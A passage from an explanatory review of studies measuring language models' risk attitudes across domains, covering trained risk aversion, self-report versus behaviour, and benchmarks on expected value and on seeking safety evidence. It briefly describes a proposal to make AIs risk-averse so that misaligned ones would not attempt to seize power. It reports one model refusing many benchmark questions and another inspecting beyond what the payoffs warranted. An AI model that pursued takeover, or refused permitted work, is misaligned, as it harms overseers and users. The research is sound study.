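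Sun and colleagues write that "absolute decision thresholds vary across domains" and base their case on the models' relative positions. Their data could not show equal standards across domains, because the three tasks have no common unit. Category 3 is a middling way to fly in one task and a middling portfolio in another. A danger rating of 60 describes obstacles and wind in one task and market turbulence in another, and in neither is it the probability of a specified loss.

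The tasks also have different penalties. In triage, underrating a critical patient does more harm than overrating a stable one. The drone uses 1% of its battery per move and loses another 2% when it hits a wall. The portfolio task has no comparable penalty, and its simulation gives all three assets the same expected return, so the volatile one adds risk for little extra reward. A decision-maker who applied the rule B/(B + L) everywhere would have different thresholds in these tasks because the benefits and losses differ, so the variation in thresholds is not evidence of a double standard either.

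A bank that wants the more cautious of two models could still learn something from their triage decisions, provided that neither behaves like Grok 4. But the bank would have to run its own tests to find out what failure rate the chosen model accepts in trading.

### How training could produce a general attitude

A model could acquire a general risk attitude when its developer trains it to behave well. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured the risk preferences of 50 models with five tasks, each repeated 100 times. In two tasks, the models described themselves, for example by rating their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In the other three, they made investment choices.

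In one of these, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model would bet everything. Some models consistently did, while others bet little or nothing. The researchers report that each model's choices were consistent across tasks and when the stakes rose to $100 and $1,000.

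They then trained several models further to be harmless, helpful and honest. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, even when they prompted the model to seek risk. The training also affected a different task, forecasting companies' investment from their earnings calls, where models with too much of this training predicted less investment than the companies made.

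One change in training made models more cautious in several tasks, as the single-attitude view predicts. But all of these tasks except the general self-descriptions were about money, so they don't show whether the same training would make a model more cautious about a pump or a dam.

### What models say about their own risk-taking

Psychologists have found that people's willingness to take risks varies from one part of life to another. In 2002, Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz published a questionnaire now known as DOSPERT (Domain-Specific Risk-Taking). It asks how likely someone is to do risky things in finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life.

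Weber and her coauthors found that few people were consistently cautious or bold in all of these areas. Much of the variation came from how risky or rewarding people thought each activity was, not from how they responded to a given level of perceived risk. Someone who invests boldly but avoids dangerous sports might still have a single risk attitude. A fair test of the single-attitude view therefore has to measure perceived risk separately, as the drone, triage and portfolio study is meant to do.

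In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models a 50-question version of DOSPERT. Scores in each area can range from 20 (most cautious) to 100. All 12 models were more willing to take social risks, such as moving to a new city, than health risks, such as smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. Social scores ranged from 52 to 74 and health scores from 20 to 52. Ethics scores were all between 20 and 28, which leaves little room to rank the models.

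The models' ranking by risk tolerance was similar between some areas but not others. Kendall's tau, calculated from the published scores, is 0.79 between finance and health but 0.21 between finance and social life. Qwen2.5-7B was the second most cautious model in social matters and the second boldest in finance. These results partly support the single-attitude view at best. They are even weaker evidence about whether models apply the same standard in every area, since smoking and moving to a new city have very different risks and benefits.

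Reasoning models, a newer kind of model that works through a problem before answering, may also be harder to measure this way. Wang, Li and Chen (2025) report in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* that these models gave very volatile answers on DOSPERT. They sometimes distinguished several situations that a question could refer to and gave a recommendation for each. That could be sensible advice, but it makes a single score less meaningful.

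A larger problem is that a model's description of itself may not match its behavior. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity as it runs. They made the same internal change while a model answered a questionnaire and while it played a gambling game. The questionnaires were DOSPERT and a general personality test. In one game the player turns over cards, and in the other the player pumps up a balloon that may burst.

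The effect depended on how the researchers had built the pattern:

- Patterns based on descriptions of risk-taking people or personality types clearly changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They did not clearly change behavior in any of the 40 corresponding combinations for the games.
- Patterns based on a model's own choices in a game changed behavior in all 16 combinations but had weak and inconsistent effects on questionnaire answers. When the researchers tried them on the other game, they kept only 7% of their effect.
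- Patterns based on direct instructions to take or avoid risks changed both. But most of their effect on behavior came from cues such as words for large quantities, and only 32% remained after the researchers removed those cues.

The 7% figure is a problem for the single-attitude view, because in both games a player decides how far to push for a reward before stopping. If one internal setting controlled risk-taking, changing it through one game should have had a substantial effect on the other. A general attitude could still exist in a form that these patterns don't capture, and much larger models may work differently.

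The experiment does show that a cautious self-description is poor evidence of cautious decisions. By combining two patterns with opposite effects, the researchers could make a model say it was more willing to take risks while it took fewer, or the reverse. This worked for 69% to 89% of such combinations. A hospital that wants to know whether a model would approve its pump should therefore test the model on realistic decisions about pumps rather than with a questionnaire.

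### Whether trained risk aversion carries over

If a model has one risk attitude, training that changes it in one domain should change it in the others. Researchers have tested this while studying how to limit the harm from AI systems with bad goals. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Such a system would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Even if its goals were bad, it might accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than risk an attempt to seize power.

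Developers could only afford to train this attitude on small gambles, so it would have to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with the open model Qwen3-8B. They trained it on low-stakes gambles and then offered it astronomically large ones, where the untrained model chose the safe option only about 2% of the time. The results depended on the training method:

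| Method | What it does | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model on worked examples of risk-averse answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | Adds examples in which two or three options are equally good | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | Trains the model to prefer a risk-averse answer to another answer | 52% |
| Activation steering | Changes the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

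Risk aversion therefore persisted after a huge increase in stakes, though not reliably. The workshop abstract for the same research reports that it transferred only partially to other kinds of stakes: GPU-hours (time on the chips that run AI models), lives saved and money for a user.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, repeated the first three methods on four newer models and added another. They wrote a short first-person description of a risk-averse agent and trained each model to act as if it always had that description in its prompt. The description specifies how averse the agent should be, using the utility function

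u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is an amount in dollars. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.684. The certainty equivalent is therefore −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. Since the gamble is worth $50 on average, the agent's risk premium is about $12. This agent isn't timid, and would take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

In the two Google Gemma models, character training carried over strongly to GPU-hours but more weakly to lives saved and money for another user. It did not consistently outperform the three older methods on these transfer tests.

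Weak transfer may be desirable. The description given to the Gemma models is about "the resources under my control," which include computing time but not people's lives. A model that followed it closely would become more cautious with GPU-hours without changing its choices about lives. If it applied the same utility function to lives, it would choose to save 39 people for certain over an even chance of saving 100, although the gamble would save 11 more people on average. Many people would not want that. But even if weaker transfer is desirable, it means that the Gemma models did not apply one level of risk aversion to everything of value.

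Models' risk-taking also depended on the form of the decision. When Dhoot and colleagues asked models to divide a budget freely instead of picking from a menu, those trained on menus often put the whole budget into the gamble. Character training worked better than menu training on this task for the Qwen models but not for the Gemma models. Where character training worked, models also described themselves as more risk-averse. Training can therefore change statements and choices together, whereas activation steering mostly changed one or the other.

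Wang and colleagues compared domains more directly. They used direct preference optimization to give models specific risk preferences about money lotteries, from strongly averse to strongly seeking. The trained models matched their targets in 85% to 98% of new two-option lotteries. The researchers then gave several of these models the DOSPERT questionnaire. The models' answers differed most on financial questions and much less on health, recreation, ethics and social life.

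The model with the most risk-seeking training also rated the questionnaire's activities as less risky than the other models did. Training intended to change how a model acts on a risk had apparently changed its estimate of the risk, or at least the estimate it reported. If such a model approved the dosing pump, it might be willing to accept more danger to patients, or it might just estimate the danger to be lower.

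## The view that newer models follow the numbers and ignore the domain

A model could also treat every domain alike because it always picks the option with the higher expected value. Its consistency would then come from that procedure and not from any particular degree of caution. In a November 2026 benchmark from the research institute Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson and colleagues argue that several of the newest models now behave almost this way. If they are right, a hospital and a bank that give such a model the same odds and stakes will get the same answer. Claude Opus 5 is the main exception among the leading models, because it became more cautious in most of the realistic scenarios.

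### The ladder of sure amounts

The benchmark's vignettes offer the same kind of choice as its token gambles. In one vignette, the model advises a government on what to plant during a drought. One crop yields either 7 tonnes per hectare or 1, with equal probability. The other yields a fixed amount, which varies between 1 and 7 tonnes across prompts. Each prompt includes only one fixed amount and doesn't mention that there are others.

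To compare tonnes with years of life or percentage returns, the researchers convert each certainty equivalent into a position on its ladder:

u = (certainty equivalent − worst outcome) / (best outcome − worst outcome).

With even odds, a risk-neutral model has u = 0.5, and a lower u means more caution. For a gamble between 1 and 7 tonnes, which averages 4, a model that switches at 3 tonnes has u = (3 − 1)/(7 − 1), or about 0.33.

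Expressing the risk premium as a percentage of the average would be simpler but misleading, because the largest possible percentage varies between vignettes. In a vignette about schools, the gamble gives average test scores of 82 or 58, so a model that always avoided it could give up at most 12 points from the gamble's average of 70, or 17%. In the crop vignette, it could give up 75%. Both are the most cautious behavior the ladder can register, and u is 0 in both.

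### The number-only baseline

A model's u could differ between two vignettes just because their numbers differ. To correct for this, the researchers set a number-only baseline using bare gambles in dollars, with average payoffs of $4, $20, $100 or $200 and four spreads, for 16 combinations. They fitted a formula to the results that predicts each model's u from a gamble's size and spread. A scenario's effect is the model's actual u minus this prediction. If the formula predicts 0.46 for a gamble shaped like the crop choice and the model's u is 0.33, the scenario has moved u by −0.13, toward caution. The researchers count a scenario as having moved a model only if the whole uncertainty interval around the effect is more than half a rung from zero.

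This correction matters more for some models than others. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had a u of about 0.48 on every bare gamble, which is as close to neutral as the rungs can show. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, varied the most, with u falling from 0.34 at an average of $4 to 0.16 at $200. Without the baseline, its caution about large numbers would look like caution about the domains that use them.

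The researchers also repeated some bare gambles with tokens instead of dollars. This made no difference for most models, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were closer to risk-neutral with tokens, so the mention of money alone changed their choices.

### How models changed between generations

The full set has 21 tests. Thirteen are vignettes, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems. The other eight are token gambles that vary who receives the tokens and what the tokens can be used for. The researchers ran all 21 on a newer and an older model from each of seven families.

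| Older model | Tests in which the scenario moved it | Newer model | Tests in which the scenario moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | GPT-5.6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 |
| Llama 3.3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6 together | 26 | Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 together | 40 |

The last row follows by subtraction from the totals, which were 65 of 131 usable tests for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones. So the overall decline comes entirely from four families. In each of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only scenario that still had an effect was an investment decision for a pension fund.

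The increase in the other three families partly reflects how the benchmark defines domain sensitivity. Scenarios moved Llama 4 in 15 of 21 tests, always toward the gamble. Yet its u was within 0.05 of neutral in 20 of the 21, so it treated medicine, transit and schools almost identically. The exception was the bare gamble, where it was much more cautious. Its written reasoning suggests that, without a story, it had no indication of whose attitude to risk to apply and used a default. A bank and a hospital using Llama 4 would see consistent behavior, despite its high domain-sensitivity count.

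Claude Opus 5 really did vary. Scenarios moved it in nine of the thirteen vignettes, always toward caution. The largest shifts came in vignettes about the model's own standing, such as how many decisions it may make without human review. But only seven vignettes concern AI, so at least two of the nine must concern human affairs. (Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many of the questions that the researchers left it out of the comparison.)

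Opus 5 was also less stable than GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 when the researchers repeated or reworded the same token gamble. The standard deviation of its certainty equivalent was 0.31 tokens, while theirs were all below 0.04. The paper calls Opus 5 the "more stable" model, but a larger standard deviation means less stability. Some of Opus 5's variation between domains may therefore be noise, although noise alone would be unlikely to push nine vignettes in the same direction.

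Anthropic's stated approach to training might explain why Opus 5 differs from other companies' models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the company's intentions for its models, says that Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and decision procedures, and accepts that this makes the models somewhat less predictable. A model trained this way might well consider more than the expected value. However, the document applies to all of Anthropic's general-access models, including Sonnet 5, whose answers did not change in any scenario, so something else must explain the difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

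### Calculating better or weighing the story less

To test whether older models were trying to maximize expected value but making arithmetic errors, the researchers had two AI models from outside the seven families read all 13,538 replies that chose the option with the lower expected value, and a sample of those that chose the higher one. The researchers did not tell the two models which model had written each reply.

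Older models could usually do the arithmetic. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies that chose the option with the lower one, and errors explained at most 5% of such choices outside the GLM family. But GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 all chose the lower expected value because of the scenario more often than their successors did. Even among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

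A second experiment helps separate models' ability to calculate from whether they ignore the domain. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on bare gambles and found two distinct groups. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximizer, and changed little when the researchers reversed the options or described gains as losses. The correlation for conversational models was below 0.5. After comparing versions of the same open models, the researchers concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was probably the main cause of the difference.

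Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the reasoning models whose choices stayed close to expected value in that study. In the Rethink Priorities benchmark, the scenario changed its choices in 13 tests, more than for any other older model in the four families that changed most. So a model can follow expected value when given only numbers and still respond to a realistic setting. Mathematical training may explain why a model follows expected value, but not why later models stopped responding to most settings.

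Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report a different trend in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. On questions about preferences, larger or more advanced models gave answers more like people's. Their draft dates from January 2026, before GPT-5.6, so the trend may have reversed since. It could also depend on the tasks, since they used classic experiments on human biases rather than a ladder of sure amounts.

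### The pension-fund vignette

In the investment vignette, the model plays a senior manager at a pension fund for public school teachers and chooses between two funds. One returns a fixed rate every year for a decade. The other is equally likely to return 12% or 2% a year, an average of 7%. In published replies, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all accepted fixed returns of 5% or 5.5%.

Opus 5 gave several reasons for choosing the fund with the lower average. The fund owes teachers fixed pensions, so a bad decade would mean cutting benefits or asking teachers and taxpayers for more money, and a surplus would help them much less than a shortfall would hurt them. The manager bets only once, so can't rely on good and bad results evening out. Managers also have a legal duty of prudence toward people who never agreed to the gamble. One reply added that a mix of the two funds would probably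 be best, but the vignette didn't allow it.

These considerations are relevant, and most of them concern who bears the loss and how heavy it is. But they don't settle the decision, because the same duty to teachers can support either choice. Pension funds typically plan on returns of about 6.5% to 7%, as noted in other replies from both Opus 5 and Gemini. A sure 5% is then certain to fall short, while the gamble has an even chance of success. The fund should gamble if any shortfall is equally bad, but take the sure return if a large shortfall is much worse than a small one.

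Compounding makes the investment vignette even harder. Over ten years, $1 grows to $3.11 at 12% a year and to $1.22 at 2%. The average is $2.16, the same as a steady return of 8.0%. A manager who cared only about expected final wealth would refuse a sure 7.5%, and the benchmark, which treats 7% as neutral, would score that manager as risk-seeking. The researchers found 82 replies containing a domain-specific calculation like this one, 74 of them in the investment vignette.

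Economists often model a more cautious manager with a formula that values final wealth W as W^(1−γ)/(1−γ). A higher γ means more risk aversion, and at γ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of W. The table shows the steady annual return that the manager would value as much as the gamble.

| Attitude to final wealth | Equivalent sure return per year |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (γ = 0) | 8.0% |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 6.9% |
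| γ = 2 | 5.8% |
| γ = 5 | 3.7% |
| γ = 10 | 2.8% |

A manager with γ = 2 would take a sure 6%, so caution at that rung is not extreme. But two of Opus 5's published replies make opposite choices about the same sure return of 5%. One accepts it on the correct grounds that it beats the gamble when γ is about 5. The other takes the gamble and values it at a sure 5.9% even when γ = 10. That value would be right if the gamble lasted one year, but here the fund is stuck with the result for ten years. Some of the apparent sensitivity to context may just be inconsistent arithmetic.

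### Why medicine and transit had less effect

Two other vignettes use similar numbers, yet neither moved GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Pro away from its baseline.

| | Medicine | Transit | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which treatment to recommend for a neurological disease | How to build a subway extension | Where to invest teachers' pensions |
| Outcomes of the gamble | 15 or 2 more years of life | Completion in 3 or 12 years | 12% or 2% a year |
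| Average | 8.5 years | 7.5 years | 7% |
| Distance of each outcome from the average | 76% | 60% | 71% |
| Who faces the uncertainty | Each patient | The whole project, once | The whole fund, once |

The numbers can't explain why only the investment vignette made these models more cautious, but the wording might. In the medical vignette, the risky drug helps half of the patients and harms the other half. If 1,000 patients take it, about 500 live another 15 years and 500 live another 2, for a total of about 8,500 years. Giving them all a drug that adds 8.5 years produces the same total, so for a policymaker who wants to maximize years of life, the risky drug is hardly a gamble. Someone might still reject it as unfair to the patients it harms, but that objection is about fairness, not risk. A model's neutrality here is therefore weak evidence of how it would judge a dosing pump whose software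 could fail in every hospital at once.

The transit vignette is a real gamble for the city but mentions no harm apart from the delay. If each extra year does about the same harm, choosing the option with the shorter average delay is reasonable. The investment vignette names a vulnerable group and makes the manager responsible for its savings.

Another possible explanation, from Mikaelson and colleagues, is that training data contains a lot of specific investment advice, so a model might repeat familiar warnings about pension risk without working out whether they apply. Its caution would then come from the domain label rather than the facts in the vignette.

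Models were also cautious about investments in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026). The study asked 12 models to choose between portfolios described by their expected return and volatility, and to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. All 12 were risk-averse to some degree. By the researchers' estimates, if the standard deviation of a portfolio returning 5% rose from 10% to 20%, the portfolio would need about 1 percentage point of extra return to remain equally attractive to Qwen3-8B, and about 4 for Ministral 3, the most cautious model. Every question was about a financial portfolio, so the study can't show whether the same numbers would have produced less caution in another setting.

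### Stated consequences and implied ones

In tests on the benchmark's scenarios, caution survived rewording better when the prompt stated a consequence of the bad outcome, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. Rewording three such prompts shifted a model's u by only 0.01 to 0.06. In three other scenarios, the bad outcome was just a lower quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and rewording shifted u by 0.15 to 0.24. For some of these, most of the shift came from adding an instruction to maximize the quantity.

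A stated consequence probably has this effect because it shows how much harm a low figure does. Suppose regulators seize a bank if its capital falls below 8% of its assets. One strategy leaves it with 9% for certain, and another gives an even chance of 14% or 6%. The risky strategy has the higher average, 10%, but also a 50% chance of seizure. A model that recognizes this will avoid the gamble whatever the wording. If the prompt mentions only the capital ratio, the model has to guess the harm, and small changes in wording can change the guess.

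In the bank example, the safe strategy can easily have the higher expected value once the loss from a seizure is included. The benchmark counts choosing that strategy as risk aversion only because it measures value by the average capital ratio. The dam operator from the running example should therefore tell a model what happens if the gates fail to open, such as how many homes would flood, as well as the percentage of operations that fail.

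The comparison rests on only six scenarios, and the researchers call their explanation tentative.

### Larger stakes

Even when gambles come without a story, the newest models don't follow expected value at every scale. In a separate experiment, the researchers offered gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. Each paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times the average, and the prompt stated the expected value, so the models didn't have to calculate it.

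| Model | Average payoff given up to avoid the gamble, at $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

At the top of the scale, Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million for certain instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Llama 4 and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of risk-neutral throughout. Qwen3-8B's result fits what Zhang and colleagues found when they offered it gambles with astronomical stakes before giving it any special training.

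The researchers don't know why the frontier models behave this way. People also become more cautious as stakes grow, and models may have learned this from human writing. Another possible cause is training for good behavior, which Ouyang and colleagues found makes models more risk-averse. Whatever the cause, a company that tests a model with $1,000 can't assume it will behave the same way with a retirement fund.

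Llama 4's risk neutrality in this experiment is also hard to reconcile with the baseline tests, where it was clearly risk-averse about bare gambles at only $200. One difference is that the baseline prompts didn't give the expected value, and a model may "follow the numbers" only when the prompt includes it.

The effect of stakes also exposes a weakness in the baseline. The baseline for the pension vignette, whose average is 7%, is a bare gamble worth about $7. But a real pension fund may hold billions of dollars, so some of the caution attributed to the investment domain could be caution about large sums. That can't be the whole explanation, because a subway extension also costs billions and the transit vignette didn't have the same effect.

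### Good judgment or neglect of relevant duties

Giving the same answer in every domain may be good judgment. If the vignette states everything that matters, a different answer for medicine than for transit would be a double standard. Following expected value also works well over many independent decisions. Suppose 100 districts each choose between a sure 3.5 tonnes per hectare and the risky crop. If their results are independent, the risky crop produces a bigger total harvest about 96% of the time. But if the same weather decides the outcome everywhere, there is a 50% chance that every district has a disastrous harvest at once, and the case for the risky crop is much weaker. Which case applies depends on the details of the scenario, so a model has to take them into account.

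Mikaelson and colleagues lean toward the less favorable reading, that newer models overlook duties and harms the numbers leave out. They describe models such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as "strikingly unswayed" by legal and ethical constraints, and say these models ignore that each additional unit of a good may be worth less than the one before.

The two readings differ on whether a model considered these duties and found them irrelevant, or never considered them. To find out, the researchers asked the judges whether replies that engaged with the story then deliberately set it aside, but the judges agreed so rarely that the researchers dropped the question. GPT-5.6's written replies mostly don't mention the scenario, which suggests that the model never considered the duties. However, a written reply may leave out considerations that influenced the choice and include others that didn't.

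Some of the benchmark's results also suggest that "neglect" is too strong a word for most of the newer models. When the gamble was for a person who would receive $10 per token, rather than for the model's own worthless tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash switched 1.06 tokens earlier on a gamble worth 10 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro switched 0.53 tokens earlier and Sonnet 5 switched 0.27 earlier, while GPT-5.6 didn't change. The first three models respond to who bears the risk, but mostly by less than the benchmark's threshold for counting a scenario as having an effect.

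The right behavior also depends on the user. A teachers' pension fund may want more caution than a venture capital firm, so a model that is risk-neutral by default will suit only one of them without further instructions. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier Rethink Priorities project by Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, examined how developers could match AI agents to their users' risk attitudes through prompts, examples or models of the users' preferences. Buchanan and Foster showed that fine-tuning can give an open model a chosen level of risk aversion quite precisely, at least for portfolios.

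For the approval decisions in the running example, a model that follows the numbers is useful only if the numbers are complete. A hospital that asks GPT-5.6 about its dosing pump should include harm to patients in the loss from a failure, because the model may not add it. If the hospital asks Opus 5 instead, it should expect the model to add considerations of its own, and should check that the model hasn't counted the same harm twice.

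### What even odds leave out

The benchmark's biggest limitation is that every gamble has even odds. A model could treat even odds correctly but react to every small probability as if it were five times as large. It would score as perfectly neutral on the benchmark, yet in the running example it would reject any system with a failure rate above 0.02%, a fifth of the proper threshold. A model that ignored small probabilities would get the same score but approve dangerous systems.

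Two studies with uneven odds offer only limited reassurance, because neither shows how a model would weigh a one-in-a-thousand disaster. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models stayed close to expected value, but they tested just three pairs of gambles. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models played the Cambridge Gambling Task, a betting game, and adjusted their bets to the odds much less than people did. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a risk-neutral player should bet as much as possible whenever the odds are favorable.

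Real decisions also rarely come with known odds. In another part of their experiment, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much as before, but most of the open reasoning models moved sharply away from expected value. A utility deciding whether to trust its gate software will have test results rather than an exact failure rate, so a model that handles stated odds well may still misjudge the decision.

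The vignettes in the Rethink Priorities benchmark exclude such uncertainty by giving the probabilities as facts. They typically add that nobody can predict the outcome, and the model can't ask for more information. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model applies the same standard of evidence in every domain.

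## The view that the domain changes how much evidence models seek

Even a model that treats stated odds the same way in every field may seek more evidence in some fields than in others. Tafveez tested this with the SAFE benchmark, which uses the same payoffs in healthcare, financial fraud, cybersecurity, content moderation and drug discovery. Each model's inspection rate varied by 10 to 16 percentage points across these fields. This is the most direct evidence so far that the domain affects how much evidence models seek, but several features of the benchmark weaken it.

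### How SAFE works

Every prompt gives the model a job and a system to launch. For example, the model may be a "clinical director" about to deploy an emergency triage assistant. Success earns 100 points, failure loses 150, and a delay or cancellation scores 0. The model first chooses whether to inspect the safety evidence or launch without it. If it inspects the evidence, it then chooses whether to halt the launch, proceed anyway, or proceed after partly mitigating the risk.

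Within each domain, Tafveez used every combination of four factors:

- the probability that an inspection reveals an issue (10%, 40% or 70%);
- the severity of the likely issue, which is negligible (a mislabeled setting), low (slightly worse output in about 2% of cases), medium (clearly worse accuracy in about 15%) or high (systematic bias against a protected group);
- the cost of inspecting (0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or an "extreme" condition in which asking for the evidence triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project);
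- the form of the evidence, which is a named report on offer, a named report that may exist somewhere in the records, or a collection of background records.

This makes 900 scenarios, and each model responded to each one five times. The main results come from the 300 scenarios that offer a named report.

| Model | Inspected overall | When issues were negligible | When issues were severe | At 10% probability | At 70% probability |
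|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | Nearly always | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | Nearly always | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

The choice of model mattered much more than the domain. Opus 4.8 inspected twice as often as o3 overall, a gap of 48 points.

### How solid the domain difference is

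Each model made 300 decisions per domain. If those decisions were independent and a model's true inspection rate were 70% in all five domains, the gap between its highest and lowest observed rates would still average about 6 points by chance. It would exceed 10 points about 5% of the time. For two domains picked in advance, the gap would exceed 7 points equally rarely, so comparing the highest rate with the lowest requires the stricter 10-point threshold. A spread of 10 to 16 points is therefore about at the limit of chance or beyond it.

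However, the decisions aren't independent, because each domain's 60 scenarios were repeated five times and a model probably gives much the same answer each time. If the repeats added no information, each domain would have only 60 independent decisions, and chance would produce an average gap of about 14 points. That estimate is too high, because every domain has the same 60 combinations of probability, severity and cost, so none got an easier set. Running the same prompts again would probably reproduce most of the spread.

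Opus 4.8's skipped inspections are also quite concentrated in one domain. It skipped only about 55 of its 1,500 inspections. Because its inspection rate varies by at least 10 points across domains, the domain where it inspected least often must account for at least 30 of those skips, which is more than half.

A more serious problem is that each domain has only one briefing memo, written by Opus 4.8 and included in all of that domain's scenarios. If the healthcare memo mentions vulnerable patients or a tight deadline, the effect of those details looks like an effect of healthcare. More repeats can't separate the memo's effect from the domain's. That would take several memos per domain, preferably by different writers.

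Three of the four models inspected most often in healthcare. If each model's top domain were random, the chance that at least three would share the same one would be about 14%. The chance that they would share healthcare is about 3%, but that figure is relevant only to someone who predicted healthcare beforehand. The models also read the same memos, so their agreement may reflect the text. They responded differently to the domains, too. GPT-5.5 inspected more often than Sonnet 4.6 in healthcare and content moderation, but less often in the other three domains.

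### What the payoffs recommend

The payoffs imply how often a model should inspect. Let p be the probability that the evidence reveals an issue and c the cost of inspecting. Suppose that every issue would make the launch fail, that a launch without an issue succeeds, and that a model halts whenever it finds an issue. Skipping the inspection then has an expected value of

100(1 − p) − 150p.

Inspecting has an expected value of

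100(1 − p) − c,

because the model avoids the loss but pays for the evidence. The difference is 150p − c, so inspecting pays when

c < 150p.

At a 10% probability, inspecting is worth up to 15 points, so it is worthwhile when it deducts 0 or 10 points but not 30 or 60, which is half of the cases. At 40% it is worth exactly 60 points, so inspecting and not inspecting are equally good when the deduction is 60. At 70% it is worth up to 105 points and is worthwhile in every case. This calculation doesn't depend on the domain, so a model that followed it would inspect equally often in all five domains.

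As the probability of a problem rises from 10% to 70%, the share of cases in which inspecting is worthwhile rises by 50 percentage points. GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose by only 14 points, Sonnet 4.6's by 21 and o3's by 13. Opus 4.8 already inspected so often that its rate could rise only slightly. The domain therefore changed these models' inspection rates about as much as the sevenfold increase in probability did.

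The 50-point figure depends on the assumptions, though. The table shows the share of the four costs at which inspecting is worthwhile under different assumptions. Where it gives a range, the share depends on how the model breaks ties.

| Assumption | Value of inspecting | p = 10% | p = 40% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every issue would cause a failure | 150p | 50% | 75–100% | 100% |
| 60% of issues would cause a failure, and the model halts for all of them | 50p | 25% | 50% | 75% |
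| Only medium and high issues would cause a failure | 150p for those, otherwise 0 | 25–38% | 38–63% | 50–63% |
| Every issue would cause a failure, but the model could also cancel without inspecting | The smaller of 150p and 100(1 − p) | 50% | 75–100% | 50–75% |

The third row fits SAFE best because Tafveez treats only medium and high findings as reasons to halt. If a model breaks ties consistently, the expected rise in that row is 25 points, not far above Sonnet 4.6's 21. If the published rates include the extreme condition, which has no numerical cost, the expected rise is closer to 20. So the models' weak response to probability isn't clearly an error.

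The last row might explain why o3 inspected slightly less often at a 70% probability than at 40%. If a launch is very likely to fail, cancelling it is better than inspecting it first. SAFE doesn't offer the choice to cancel in the first stage, but the prompt mentions that cancelling scores 0, so o3 may have reasoned as if it could cancel.

Opus 4.8 sought more evidence than the points justified. When the likely issue was negligible, nothing in the report could have been a reason to halt, but the model still inspected 85% of the time. Even if it inspected in every extreme case and every case where the report required no points, it must have spent points on the report in at least 75% of the cases that required them. A very risk-averse decision-maker wouldn't do this either, because the information couldn't change the decision. Opus may have acted as if the issue might not be negligible, or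 it may treat inspection as something a responsible person always does.

Tafveez also changed one detail at a time in selected cases where a model had skipped the inspection. Making the inspection free changed the decision in at least 91% of these cases for every model. Raising the probability to 70% changed it in 66% for Opus 4.8, but only 30% for Sonnet 4.6, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for o3. Yet Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in more than 90% of its explanations, so a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what determines how much evidence it seeks. Tafveez didn't change the domain in this experiment, which would have tested the domain's effect more directly.

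### Why healthcare might attract more inspection

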